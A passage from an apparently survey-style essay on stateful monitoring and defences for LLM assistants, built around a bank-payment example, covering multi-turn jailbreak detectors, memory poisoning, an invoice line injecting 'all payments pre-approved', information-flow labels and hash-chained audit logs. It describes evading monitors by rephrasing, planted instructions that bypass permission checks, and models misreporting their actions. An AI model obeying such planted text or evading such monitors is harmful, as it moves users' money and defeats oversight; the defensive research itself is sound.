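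Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, come closest to the older dialogue systems. Their monitor uses 52 fixed text patterns to fill in 15 yes-or-no facts at each turn, such as whether the user has stated a harmful aim, whether the reply contains procedural detail, and whether it is an effective refusal. Ten rules then define which combinations are forbidden. One of them is

F(harmful aim ∧ X(request to continue ∧ detailed help))

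F means "at some turn", X means "at the next turn", and ∧ means "and". The rule applies if the user states a harmful aim, then asks the model to continue, and the model gives detailed help without refusing. All ten rules require substantive help from the model, so a suspicious question alone can't set off an alarm. In live use, the monitor holds back each reply until it has checked the rules. Each alarm lists the rule, the turns involved and the text that matched.

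The bank could write a rule for a changed phone number followed by a payment to a new payee. If the rule covered only adjacent turns, an attacker could avoid it by asking for the account balance in between. The state would therefore need to keep the fact "phone number changed in this session" across later turns. Li and colleagues use lasting facts of this kind to connect a request to an aim the user stated much earlier.

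They also ran a good test of whether information from earlier turns helps, keeping the extracted facts the same and comparing the four rules that apply within a single turn with the full set, which also includes six rules that span two turns. On an English collection, the full set caught 172 more of the 2,005 unsafe conversations and wrongly flagged 14 more of the 1,634 safe ones. On SafeMTData, a collection of gradual attacks, it caught 184 more of the 1,680 unsafe conversations and wrongly flagged 5 more of the 1,154 safe ones.

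SafeMTData is also one of the collections on which Corll's detector found nothing, although it and SpecGuard both use fixed text patterns. This is probably because Corll's patterns match the stock phrases of an attack, while SpecGuard's match harmful aims and what the model gave in reply. An attacker who knows the patterns can still rephrase to avoid them, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that publishing the rules could help people evade them. They prove that the monitor applies its rules correctly, but the proof assumes the 15 facts are true, so if a pattern wrongly flags a novelist's question as a harmful aim, the monitor will apply its rules to a false fact.

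### Simply reading the whole conversation

A guardrail doesn't need a state of its own if it can reread the full transcript at every turn. A fair comparison would test stateful designs against such a guardrail, but many leave it out. Li and colleagues, for example, gave the competing guardrails one turn at a time.

Mishra and colleagues provide the best evidence for it. They tested detectors on 750 attacks written by people and 222 ordinary chats, each with three user messages so that detectors couldn't tell them apart by length. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen ordinary chat. Guessing would give an AUROC of .5.

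| Detector | How it uses the conversation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | Reads all of it | .997 |
| CRA-Net, built by Mishra and colleagues | Tracks signals from turn to turn | .919 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion parameters | Reads all of it | .695 |

Qwen3Guard, a small, freely available classifier that rereads the whole conversation, did better than CRA-Net, a network designed to track risk. CRA-Net was at some disadvantage because it had trained only on artificial conversations. The performance gap between the two classifiers that read the whole conversation was much larger than the gap between Qwen3Guard and CRA-Net, so the choice of classifier may matter more than whether it keeps a state.

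Mishra and colleagues also combined three human-readable signals with fixed weights: how far the conversation had moved from its starting subject, how much sensitive information it had accumulated, and how quickly the model's refusals were declining. The combination scored only about .60 on their own benchmark, so being readable doesn't by itself make a state a good basis for detection.

Albrethsen and colleagues found that three models detected attacks less well when given the whole conversation than when given only the last five turns. With only the last five turns, F1 rose from .65 to .67 for Granite Guardian, from .58 to .65 for GPT-5 Nano, and from .42 to .51 for Llama Guard 4. A larger version of Qwen3Guard scored .51 either way. The researchers suggest that the harmless parts of a long conversation dilute the evidence of an attack.

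Differences between the tests probably explain much of the conflict. Three messages leave little room for dilution, while the conversations in the DeepContext test had up to 49 turns. The harmless chats in the first test were also ordinary, which makes them easier to tell from attacks than legitimate conversations about dangerous subjects. AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks conversations, while F1 also depends on its threshold. In the DeepContext test, Qwen3Guard was usually right when it raised an alarm (84%) but caught only 36% of attacks, so a lower threshold might have helped.

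Rereading is therefore a strong choice for short conversations, but the evidence for long ones is weaker. Both tests used small guardrail models. A current frontier model would probably lose track less often, but running it at every turn would cost more. A bank that takes this approach should give the monitor the original transcript, because the assistant's compacted context may leave out the turns in which the attack began.

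### Forecasting harm while the model is writing

*AERIC* (2026) takes its evidence from the model's activations instead of the text. It uses small probes to forecast whether harmful content is about to begin, and combines three scores for each token:

*g*ₜ = *f*ₜ − α*c*ₜ + β*r*ₜ

Here *f*ₜ estimates whether harm is imminent, *c*ₜ measures signs of safe or supportive content, and *r*ₜ measures how far the answer has drifted towards an unsafe response to the same prompt. The weights α and β are fixed. The formula includes the second term because an emotional answer can be appropriate. The monitor then smooths the result, giving 30% of the weight to the newest token and 70% to the previous total.

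This total is a small state, but it covers only the answer in progress and doesn't carry over to the next turn. To detect a gradual attack, the monitor depends on the model's activations to reflect earlier turns.

On a set of conversations where harm depends on context, the monitor's AUROC was .714, compared with .683 for a version of Qwen3Guard that checks text as it is generated. On harmful advice, the scores were .858 and .822. The monitor slowed the model by 2.3%, while Qwen3Guard slowed it by 79.4%. For tests with openly harmful requests, the researchers chose a threshold that flagged at most 10% of the safe examples in their calibration data. At that threshold, with one of the two models they tested, the monitor flagged 64% of the requests from one collection within 64 tokens. A service that cut off one safe answer in ten would be very annoying to use, so a bank, for example, would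 need a stricter threshold and would catch fewer harmful requests.

### How many false alarms are too many

The table below lists the available detection and false-alarm rates. Only rows from the same test are directly comparable. The false-alarm rates for DeepContext and Granite Guardian are calculated from their published precision and recall.

| Detector and test | What it uses from earlier turns | Detected | False alarms |
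|---|---|---|---|
| Corll's formula | Suspicious phrases | 90.8% | 1.2% |
| DeepContext | 2,048 numbers | 83% | About 3.5% |
| Granite Guardian, same test as DeepContext | Text of the last five turns | 57% | About 3% |
| SpecGuard, English | Yes-or-no facts | 96.9% | 10.7% |
| WildGuard, same English test | Nothing | 48.8% | 0.9% |
| SpecGuard, Chinese | Yes-or-no facts | 98.4% | 2.8% |
| SpecGuard, SafeMTData | Yes-or-no facts | 90.7% | 3.6% |

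Even these false positive rates would produce many false alarms in ordinary use, where attacks are much rarer than in a test. Suppose the bank has 100,000 sessions a day and 10 of them are attacks. With DeepContext's rates, it would catch about 8 attacks and flag about 3,500 innocent customers, or more than 400 for every attack it caught. With a false positive rate of 1.2%, it would still flag about 1,200.

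Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. The bank could reasonably ask 3,500 customers to confirm a payment in its app, but not freeze their accounts, so a sensitive detector is best paired with a mild response.

### OpenAI's safety summaries

Among consumer products, ChatGPT has the best-documented explicit state of this kind. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (14 May 2026) describes "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier, safety-relevant parts of a user's conversations. They address cases in which a request looks harmless in a new conversation but would cause concern alongside something the user said in a previous one.

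A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI distinguishes them from general personalisation and long-term memory. It keeps them for a limited time but doesn't specify how long. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a note, how much earlier context it should cover, and how long the model should consider it. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to respond to this context, for example by calming the situation, refusing to give harmful details or suggesting safer alternatives.

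OpenAI tested how often the model gave the intended safe response in difficult simulated cases:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% improvement | 16% improvement |
| Across conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% improvement | 52% improvement |

The notes probably contributed little to the result in the first row, because earlier messages in the same conversation are usually still available and OpenAI also changed the model's policies and training. The second row is better evidence of the notes' effect, but it combines that effect with the effect of training the model to use them. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so if the 50% is a relative improvement, safe responses might have risen from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

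In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between responses with and without the notes. OpenAI doesn't report how often the system writes a note about someone who is not at risk.

The notes are an explicit state that works as a reminder. Because they are sentences rather than fixed fields, they can record that a user was describing a friend, or that the user later felt better.

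### When the note is wrong

The average factuality score of 4.34 doesn't show how serious the errors are. The same average could mean that two-thirds of the notes have a minor flaw, if every note scored 4 or 5, or that about one in six is badly wrong, if every note scored 1 or 5.

Suppose a novelist discusses a character who plans to poison a colleague, and the note kept from that conversation records that the user has considered poisoning a colleague. A week later, the novelist asks about the side effects of a medicine. A model with access to the original conversation could see that the plot was fictional. If it has only the note, which reads as fact and seems to fit the question, it may refuse to answer, and the novelist won't know why.

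The harm depends on the response. An unnecessary suggestion to call a crisis line does little harm, and most people would accept it if it helped someone else. Withholding information about medication is more serious, particularly from someone who needs it for their own care. A person who once mentioned suicidal thoughts and has since recovered may also be hurt if the assistant keeps treating them as fragile, and may be less open next time. The test with everyday chats would probably not detect these harms, because they affect only a few people.

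Missing notes are dangerous too, because a later request may look harmless if the system fails to write a note about a person in real danger. The factuality score measures only the notes that exist, so it can't reveal this error.

Better wording would reduce the damage. "The user wrote that they couldn't go on, while discussing their job" leaves room for interpretation, while "The user is suicidal" states an uncertain judgement as fact. A note should also cite the messages it is based on, so that a model or a reviewer can check them before taking drastic action. It should record later corrections too. An expiry date limits how long a mistake can last, but how long a company should keep such notes and whether users may see them are also privacy questions.

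The bank would face the same problem if its assistant recorded "Customer may be acting under a fraudster's instructions". The note might prevent a theft, but if it was based on a joke, it might delay the customer's payment to a builder the following week. As with the detectors, the bank could ask an extra question because of an uncertain note but should require stronger evidence before refusing a payment.

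### Pressure that changes what a model says it believes

A user can also manipulate an assistant openly, by disagreeing until it gives in. Suppose the assistant correctly tells the customer that a line in an invoice can't waive the payment limit. The customer, or someone using the customer's account, insists ten times that it can. If the assistant then agrees, it has changed its position without any new evidence.

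*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) distinguishes revision, a change of view that follows from evidence, from drift, a change that results only from conversational influence. It cites work by Geng and colleagues, who found that models such as GPT-4 and Claude expressed different positions after long conversations.

BeliefShift consists of 2,400 simulated histories, each with 10 to 50 sessions, in which a user's opinions on health, politics, personal values or products may change. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had to estimate the user's current opinions. Giving a model the five most relevant earlier sessions improved its tracking of evidence-based changes by an average of .09 on a scale from 0 to 1, but barely changed its drift score. Myakala and colleagues conclude that retrieving a user's earlier beliefs doesn't stop a model from nudging the user away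 from them.

The experiment gives little support for that conclusion. The histories were already written when the models read them, so no model could influence a user. The drift score is also hard to interpret. It is 1 minus the similarity between the change in the model's estimate and the actual change in the user's opinion. If the user's opinion stays exactly the same, the formula gives a perfect score whatever the model estimates. If the opinion changes slightly, a model that follows the change correctly gets a lower score than one that misses it.

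Another of their measures would be more useful if researchers applied it to the model's own views. The Evidence Sensitivity Index is

ESI = share of updates when there is new evidence − share of updates when there is none

A model that changes its answer only for good reasons would score 1, and one that changes it equally often in response to evidence and to insistence would score 0. When models estimated users' opinions with access to earlier sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored .63, GPT-4o .42 and the small Llama 3 8B .19. The bank could test its assistant the same way by sometimes providing a valid confirmation and sometimes only repeating the demand.

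A record of the assistant's commitments could make such changes visible during a conversation. Each entry would contain the position, the turn where the assistant stated it, and the reason. The entry for the invoice might be "Turn 6: the invoice can't waive the limit, because the customer didn't write it." If the assistant later contradicts this, a monitor can check whether the change has a good reason, such as a confirmation through the bank's app, or follows only a tenth repetition of the same claim.

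The transcript already contains both statements, but a monitor would have to pick them out and recognise that they conflict. The record would also keep the reason, which the assistant may have worked out in reasoning that the harness later discarded.

A record of commitments could also reinforce a model's errors, since models in multi-turn conversations already tend to rely on their own early mistakes. If the assistant wrongly said at turn 3 that rent payments always need confirmation, the customer should be able to correct it by pointing to the £900 exception. The monitor should therefore allow changes but require a reason for them. For payments, it should also check the reason against a source outside the conversation, because a persistent user can keep supplying reasons.

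## Whether the state record itself can be manipulated

If the line about pre-approved payments in the turn 6 invoice enters the record as something the customer said, ordinary code will apply it to every later payment, and whoever wrote the invoice won't need to argue with the bank's assistant. The more firmly a record governs a system, the more an attacker gains by changing it. The attacker doesn't need direct access to the record, because a model usually fills it in from text, some of which outsiders write.

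### False entries that outlast the conversation

An injection in a transcript normally affects the model only while the text is in its context, but a stored entry can last for months. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep state between sessions. It points out that a poisoned memory can take effect long after the attacker's session has ended, and that filtering the current prompt won't help because the memory is already stored. Stored information can also gain influence it never had in conversation. For example, a remembered preference can set the details of a later action without anyone checking where it came from.

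*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes two ways to manipulate an agent's memory. In the first, people with access to a shared memory store could add harmful entries without lowering the agent's normal accuracy, so routine testing would probably miss them. In the second, the attacker had no access to the store. A web agent read one manipulated page, saved instructions from it, and later recalled them on other websites, bypassing permission checks.

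If the bank's assistant keeps notes between sessions, it might write "Customer pre-approves invoices from this company" after turn 9. The company's next invoice could then contain nothing suspicious, and the assistant could still pay it without asking for confirmation.

### When a claim loses its source

A state record can become misleading without an attack. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes "authority collapse", in which a system stores a claim but drops the limits that came with its source. For example, an assistant may store "The user lives in Seattle" whether the user or a third party said so, although only the user's own statement justifies changing their profile. The third party's claim may well be true, but it still doesn't authorise the change.

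The researchers built 350 pairs of customer service conversations. In one conversation of each pair, the user stated a fact or instruction. In the other, the same content came only from a source such as an outside document or the assistant's own suggestion, and the user never adopted it. Seven models then condensed the conversations into lasting memories, following seven sets of instructions, most adapted from widely used memory systems. In 48 of the 49 combinations of model and instructions, at least one claim gained authority its source didn't have. In the remaining combination, the model stored none of the unauthorised claims.

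On average, the models gave too much authority to 17.8% of the unauthorised claims, kept 8.2% with their limits intact, and left out the other 74.0%. Much of the apparent safety therefore came from leaving claims out. When told to keep the claims, the models gave too much authority to 55.8% of them. Also telling the models to record who had made each claim and whether the user had endorsed it reduced this to 9.9%.

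Zhan and colleagues then gave seven models a stored claim and a later task that depended on it. An ideal model would act on the claim if and only if it was authorised.

| What the model receives | Acts on unauthorised claims | Acts on authorised claims |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim, with a general warning about unreliable memories | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The claim, with its source described in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
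| The claim, with a correct authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim, with its source in words and a correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

The models could not tell the two cases apart from the claim alone. The warning made them more hesitant about both, while the label helped them treat the cases differently. But the label was only a reminder, and a model could ignore it. GPT-5.4 mini still acted on 33.1% of the unauthorised claims when they had correct labels, while the other six models averaged about 1.2%.

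In a test of the whole process, one model wrote the memories and acted on them, while another identified the message each memory came from so that code could label it. Unauthorised actions fell from 59 in 350 cases (16.9%) to none, and success on authorised tasks hardly changed (39.7% to 40.0%). The result is encouraging, but the system had stored only 139 of the 350 unauthorised claims, and no failures in 139 cases is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2%. The acting model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was also among the best at obeying labels.

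### Labels that follow the data

A label is more useful if it stays attached to the information and if code, rather than a model, acts on it. Information-flow control, an established technique in computer security, works this way instead of trying to recognise malicious text. The reason, according to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of the field, is that unsafe behaviour can come from what a piece of text influences, even if its content looks harmless.

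Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a system called FIDES at Microsoft. It works as follows:

1. Each piece of data gets a label for whether the system trusts its source and another for who may read it. By default, the user's messages are trusted, while a public web page is not.
2. Anything derived from several pieces of data inherits all their restrictions. Trusted text combined with untrusted text is untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Cara may read one document and Bob, Cara and Dan another, only Bob and Cara may read a summary of both.
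3. When a tool returns data with tighter restrictions than the current context, FIDES hides the data in a variable. The model that plans the work sees only the variable's name, which it can pass to another tool.
4. If the planner needs to know something about the hidden text, it can ask a second model that has no tools. The system can restrict the answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no.
5. Before a tool runs, code checks the labels against a policy. A typical policy allows a consequential action only if the decision to take it came from trusted data.

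Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025. It plans more in advance than FIDES, which plans one step at a time. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that CaMeL's planning model writes a complete program from the user's request before the system reads any outside data. A separate, quarantined model then reads that data and supplies values to the program, while an interpreter enforces access rules. FIDES can choose to read a hidden text in full, but its context then becomes untrusted, which restricts what it can do afterwards.

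CaMeL guarantees that outside text can't add steps to the plan or change their order. Outside text can still affect the values in those steps and which of the planned branches the program follows, so the access rules must cover both. FIDES guarantees that no action goes ahead if its labels break the policy. The guarantee covers direct flows of information but not indirect ones, so someone who could see which tools the agent used might still infer a little about confidential data. Both guarantees depend on correct labels and an honest user. Neither design would stop a thief who got into the customer's account, since the thief's messages would count as trusted.

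### What the labels cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data that an agent reads. With GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, while 21 succeeded against FIDES with its policy checks off and none with them on. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

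| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The checks usually reduced task completion less for FIDES than for an ordinary agent, but in banking FIDES still completed only about half of the tasks. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids, and Costa and colleagues regard those failures as intended. Other failures happened because GPT-4o confused the variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% with GPT-4o. Both models are now old, and a current one would probably make fewer such mistakes, but it still couldn't complete tasks that the policy blocks.

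Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, report that CaMeL and FIDES reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. This is presumably an average across settings, since FIDES lost more than that in banking. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL's design to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and these agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Misleading content on the screen could still make an agent follow the wrong branch of its plan.

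Applying rules to each part of an action separately can recover some of the lost work. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to their boss. The page has to influence the body of the email but should never influence the address. Their system, PACT, therefore sets a required level of trust for each field of a tool call. On the three strongest of the five models they tested, it stopped every AgentDojo attack and completed 38.1% to 46.4% of tasks, 8 to 16 percentage points more than CaMeL at the same level of security.

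Kolluri and colleagues instead tell the planning model about the policies, so that it can avoid steps that the code would block. Their agent, PRUDENTIA, can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data. If an email lists ten jobs for the agent, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. With o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without asking the user anything, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action. For a bank that would otherwise ask about every payment, labels could therefore mean fewer interruptions.

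Endorsement doesn't suit a document that mixes good and bad information. A customer who endorsed the whole invoice to let the assistant use the amount would also endorse the line about pre-approval. The bank should instead ask about single facts, such as the amount or the payee.

Labels also tend to spread. Once an assistant with a memory has read one untrusted document, a cautious system marks everything it produces afterwards as untrusted. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, studied this "label creep" by simulating groups of agents without using language models. Dividing work among more agents and confining sensitive tools to a few of them each reduced the spread, but no arrangement prevented it. They conclude that systems also need safe ways to relax a label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests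 that authenticated sources, such as signed documents, might justify less restrictive labels. A supplier's signature could be good evidence of an invoice's amount, but not of what the customer has approved.

### The bank's record with labels

With source labels, the record for the running example would look like this at turn 9:

| Turn | Entry | Source | What the entry can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask above £200 | Customer | Set the limit for all payments |
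| 4 | No need to ask up to £900 | Customer | Relax the limit for today's rent |
| 6 | "All payments pre-approved" | Invoice | Nothing, except appear as the invoice's claim |
| 6 | Payee's account number | Invoice | Fill in a proposed payment for the customer to check |
| 9 | Pay £450 | Customer | Propose a payment |

The code accepts only entries from the customer as permission for the assistant to make the £450 payment without asking. It therefore ignores the pre-approval line in the invoice, and the assistant asks before paying. More persuasive wording in the invoice would not change this.

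The account number is a less obvious problem. The customer said only "Pay the invoice, £450", so the number comes from an untrusted document. A rule like PACT's would block the payment until the customer had approved the number. This is inconvenient but sensible, because changing the account number on a genuine invoice is a familiar kind of fraud.

The customer pasted the invoice into a message, and FIDES trusts user messages by default. The labels that Zhan and colleagues used likewise depend on whether a message came from the user, the assistant or a tool. Either system could therefore give the invoice line the customer's authority. The bank could avoid this by having customers upload documents as files, which the bank's code would label as outside material. A model could try to pick out pasted text instead, but it would have to read the attacker's text to do so.

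### Permissions kept outside the prompt

Once the customer confirms the payment, the system also has to record whether it has already used that confirmation. Suppose the £450 goes out but the payment service's reply gets lost. The assistant has no record that the payment succeeded, so it tries again, and the customer could pay £900 in total. A single-use token, a code that authorises one payment, won't prevent the second payment if the software issues a new token for the same confirmation.

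Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, tested how often agents repeat an action when its outcome is uncertain. Across 10,152 runs with three families of models, the agents proposed an equivalent action again 39.8% of the time, and 58.0% of the time when an acknowledgement had gone missing. The researchers' system, CapLease, stores each authorisation as

α = (σ, *e*, *b*)

where σ is the exact action, including the payee and amount, *e* is the user's confirmation, and *b* is the number of times the system may use it. For the invoice, *b* is 1. Before it contacts the payment service, CapLease records that it is using the authorisation, and only one process can do this for each permitted use. It marks the use as complete when a receipt arrives. If the system crashes in between, it retries with the same identifier, so a payment service that recognises the identifier returns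 the earlier result instead of paying again.

CapLease prevented every duplicate in the tests, but so did an ordinary server that kept the same records, so the protection comes from a lasting count of uses rather than a special kind of token. A second payment is still possible if the payment service can't detect a repeated identifier.

But counting the uses of one approval doesn't enforce a combined limit. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes two agents that share the task of buying one item. Each stays within its own limit, but together they buy two. To prevent this, one agent has to reserve the purchase before the other can act. The bank has a similar problem if its assistant can pay the £450 invoice in three instalments of £150, none of which exceeds £200. The code would have to add up all payments towards the same invoice.

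Permissions may also need to lapse when circumstances change. If the company sends a corrected invoice for £520 after the customer has confirmed £450, the old confirmation shouldn't cover the new amount. But the customer shouldn't have to repeat the £200 limit or the rent exception either. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Closure Graph*, handle this by recording which permissions depend on which instructions and facts. If Δ is the set of entries that changed, the system rechecks

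*I* = Δ ∪ {everything that depends on Δ}

and leaves the rest alone. StateForge does something similar when it removes conclusions that depended on an outdated instruction. Here, the corrected amount would invalidate only the confirmation, and the assistant would ask only about the £520.

The researchers tested the method with three models on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks. The number of runs in which an agent changed data without proper authorisation fell from 75 to 8 out of 492, and task success stayed the same or improved in five of the six combinations of model and task type. They then built cases in which permissions or facts changed before an action, and allowed each method up to four questions. Their method completed 91.7% of these cases safely. Cancelling every permission after a change completed only 37.5%, because the system ran out of questions, and reusing old approvals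 completed 25.0%. These cases show that the mechanism works, but not how often such changes happen in practice. The main tests also used simulated users, who may be more patient than bank customers.

A list of current permissions isn't enough to work out what should lapse. Suppose both holders of a joint account have approved a payee, and one of them withdraws approval. The permission should survive if the other holder's approval was independent, but not if it relied on the withdrawn one. Before the withdrawal, "payee approved" is the right entry in both cases. *ResidualAuth* (2026) makes this point about delegated permissions in general, and concludes that a system must preserve every distinction that could affect a later decision. The bank's record would need to include who granted each permission and what it depended on.

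Text from a model shouldn't be able to revive a permission that has ended. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a design in which reopening a permission requires a new event from a trusted source, such as a person's approval. The rent exception would therefore stay expired after midnight, even if a careless summary the next day still contained "up to £900 is fine".

### Who assigns the labels

All of these safeguards fail if the labels are wrong. When Xu and colleagues deliberately marked outside text as having the user's authority, unsafe actions went through in 9,020 of 9,584 cases (94.1%). CapLease would still correctly count how many times such an authorisation was used, even though the customer never gave it.

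Models often assign these labels, and their accuracy varies. In the full test by Zhan and colleagues, the labels were right for 98.7% of 4,453 memories and gave too much authority to 0.6%, or about 27. The automatic labels in PACT were right only 77.4% of the time on 20 real tools. The tasks differed because PACT has to trace values through a series of tool calls, while the memory system only has to find the message a claim came from. An attacker would also focus on the cases a model gets wrong. Shah and Kathrotia warn that a model that assigns labels has to read untrusted text, so it is also a target for prompt injection.

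Leaving the state implicit avoids false labels only because there are no labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that a language model processes its context as one stream of tokens, which may combine several sources. Markers in the stream show which messages came from the user and which from a tool, but nothing forces the model to treat the two kinds of message differently. When Kolluri and colleagues tested web-browsing agents, planted text diverted unprotected agents in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and website. The models were GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini and o4-mini, and current ones probably resist better. But better resistance wouldn't give the bank's code anything to check before a payment.

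In the transcript, the pre-approval line remains in the middle of an invoice, so a careful reader can see its source, and it normally stops mattering when the session ends. A state record that contains "all payments pre-approved" with no source, or with the wrong one, hides where the line came from and may last for years. A record without reliable source labels may therefore be more dangerous than no record, particularly if code enforces it.

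The bank can limit how much it relies on a model's judgement. Its code can label text by how it arrived, such as through the customer's chat box or in an uploaded file, and prevent the model from changing the label. The model can extract the customer's limits before it reads any outside documents, as Shah and Kathrotia suggest for summaries. The bank can require confirmation in its app before accepting any entry that would loosen a limit. Entries that tighten a limit need less protection because a false one usually leads only to an extra question for the customer, although an attacker could use many of them to obstruct payments.

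If the model misread the customer's own words, for example by counting the invoice as rent, no provenance label would reveal the error, because the label would still correctly give the customer as the source.

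## What an auditor can reconstruct, and the cost in privacy

Suppose the bank's assistant counts the invoice as rent and sends the £450. The customer complains, and an auditor has to find out what the customer and the assistant said, what the system treated as true when it paid, and which input caused the payment.

The transcript shows what each side said, but not whether the assistant thought the limit was £200, £900 or no longer in force.

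To find that out, the auditor needs the state from turn 9. If the bank overwrites its record with each change, the current version may not help, because the customer may have changed the limit since. If the assistant works without a record, the nearest substitute is the exact context it received, which after compaction may differ greatly from the transcript.

Even a complete copy of the state may not show what caused the payment. Suppose the record contained "all payments pre-approved", copied from the invoice. The assistant may have paid because of that entry, or because it treated the order at turn 9 as consent. Removing the entry would prevent a repeat only if the entry was the cause.

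### Recording each transfer of state

Most logs of AI agents list calls to the model and its tools. Shah and Kathrotia argue that many failures happen between those calls, when the harness moves information from one place to another. They distinguish four stores: the working context (including the KV cache), the session history, the memory that lasts between sessions, and the outside environment, such as files or a payment service. Their design also records each of eight kinds of transfer.

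| Transfer | What happens | What the harness records |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Outside material enters the context | Its source, trust and sensitivity labels |
| Context assembly | The harness loads rules, tool descriptions and memories | Which versions it loaded and which memories it admitted |
| Compaction | A summary replaces older turns | Which constraints survived, and where the full text is |
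| Memory write | The agent saves something for later | The passages it came from and its authority label |
| Consolidation | The system merges or rewrites memories | The sources of each new entry and the entries it replaces |
| Action | The agent uses a tool | The details, the time, the approval and how often the system has used that approval |
| Rollback | The system restores an earlier point | Which saved copies and which cache it restored |
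| Delegation | One agent gives work to another | The task, the permissions and the result |

Ordinary code in the harness writes these records, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. The records go into a store that the agent can't alter.

To make later changes visible, the harness links the records with hashes. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and even a small change to the text produces a different one. Each fingerprint also covers the one before it:

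*h*ₙ = hash(record *n*, *h*ₙ₋₁)

If someone changes the limit in record 3 from £200 to £2,000, the record's fingerprint no longer matches the copy in record 4. Deleting or reordering records in the middle of the log also causes a mismatch.

A person who controls the whole log could still recompute every later fingerprint. Shah and Kathrotia say their design doesn't protect against this. This is a serious gap in a dispute between a customer and a bank, because the bank runs the log. The bank could reduce it by regularly giving the latest fingerprint to an outside party. Shah and Kathrotia describe one system, the Agent Flight Recorder, that can publish fingerprints on a public ledger.

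A hash chain also can't show that a record was true when the software wrote it. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for tamper-evident records of agent runs, gives an example from its own software. When the system replayed a run, it filled in a field for the number of tool calls it had replaced with stored results. It had replaced none, but it copied the total number of tool calls into that field and sealed the false figure into the evidence. The developers later corrected the field.

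### A test with planted faults

Shah and Kathrotia tested their records on 240 runs, half of them harmless and half with planted faults. The faults came in six types, with 20 runs of each:

- outside text that carried a forged source
- a summary that dropped a user's constraint
- a stored memory that claimed more authority than its source had
- an approval that the agent used again after a rollback
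- a rollback that left the old KV cache in place
- a second agent that exceeded its permissions or received untrusted data

For comparison, they checked the same runs using only a log of tool calls, and again using traces in OpenTelemetry's format for generative AI, a widely used standard.

| Log | Violations caught | Harmless runs flagged | Responsible step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
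| Standard traces | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Transfer records, checked by code alone | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, with all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The standard traces contained no lasting record of approvals, so the monitor flagged many actions that the user had approved. Most of the improvement came from simple code checks, such as comparing identifiers before and after a summary. These checks missed only constraints that a summary had lost through paraphrase, and a check by a model caught most of those.

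The researchers removed parts of the records to find out which information mattered most. The share of faults traced to the right step fell from 98.3% to 48.3% without the links from each piece of text to its sources, to 65.0% without approvals and cache identifiers, and to 83.3% without the record of what each rewrite had changed. The links back to turns 1, 4 and 6 would therefore probably be the most valuable part of the bank's log.

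These results show that the records can reveal the faults they were built to reveal. Shah and Kathrotia designed both the faults and the records, and the other logs could hardly have caught several of the faults because they had no field for them. Nobody has yet tested the design on failures in live use, which may also involve things that no field covers. If the bank's harness made the assistant name the permission behind each payment, the log would show that the assistant had relied on the rent exception, but not why it had regarded an invoice as rent.

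Existing methods do far worse on ordinary logs. On Who&When, a collection of failures by groups of agents, the best of the first three methods tried found the responsible step in 14.2% of cases. Those logs lack the information in the transfer records, so the figure doesn't show how well auditors would do with logs that include it.

The records are small and quick to write. They averaged 524 bytes each, so a run with 1,000 transfers would produce about half a megabyte, excluding the full text and any screenshots. Writing one took a median of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds for seven kinds of transfer and 81.6 microseconds for compaction. The model's check for lost constraints would add more overhead, but Shah and Kathrotia did not measure how much.

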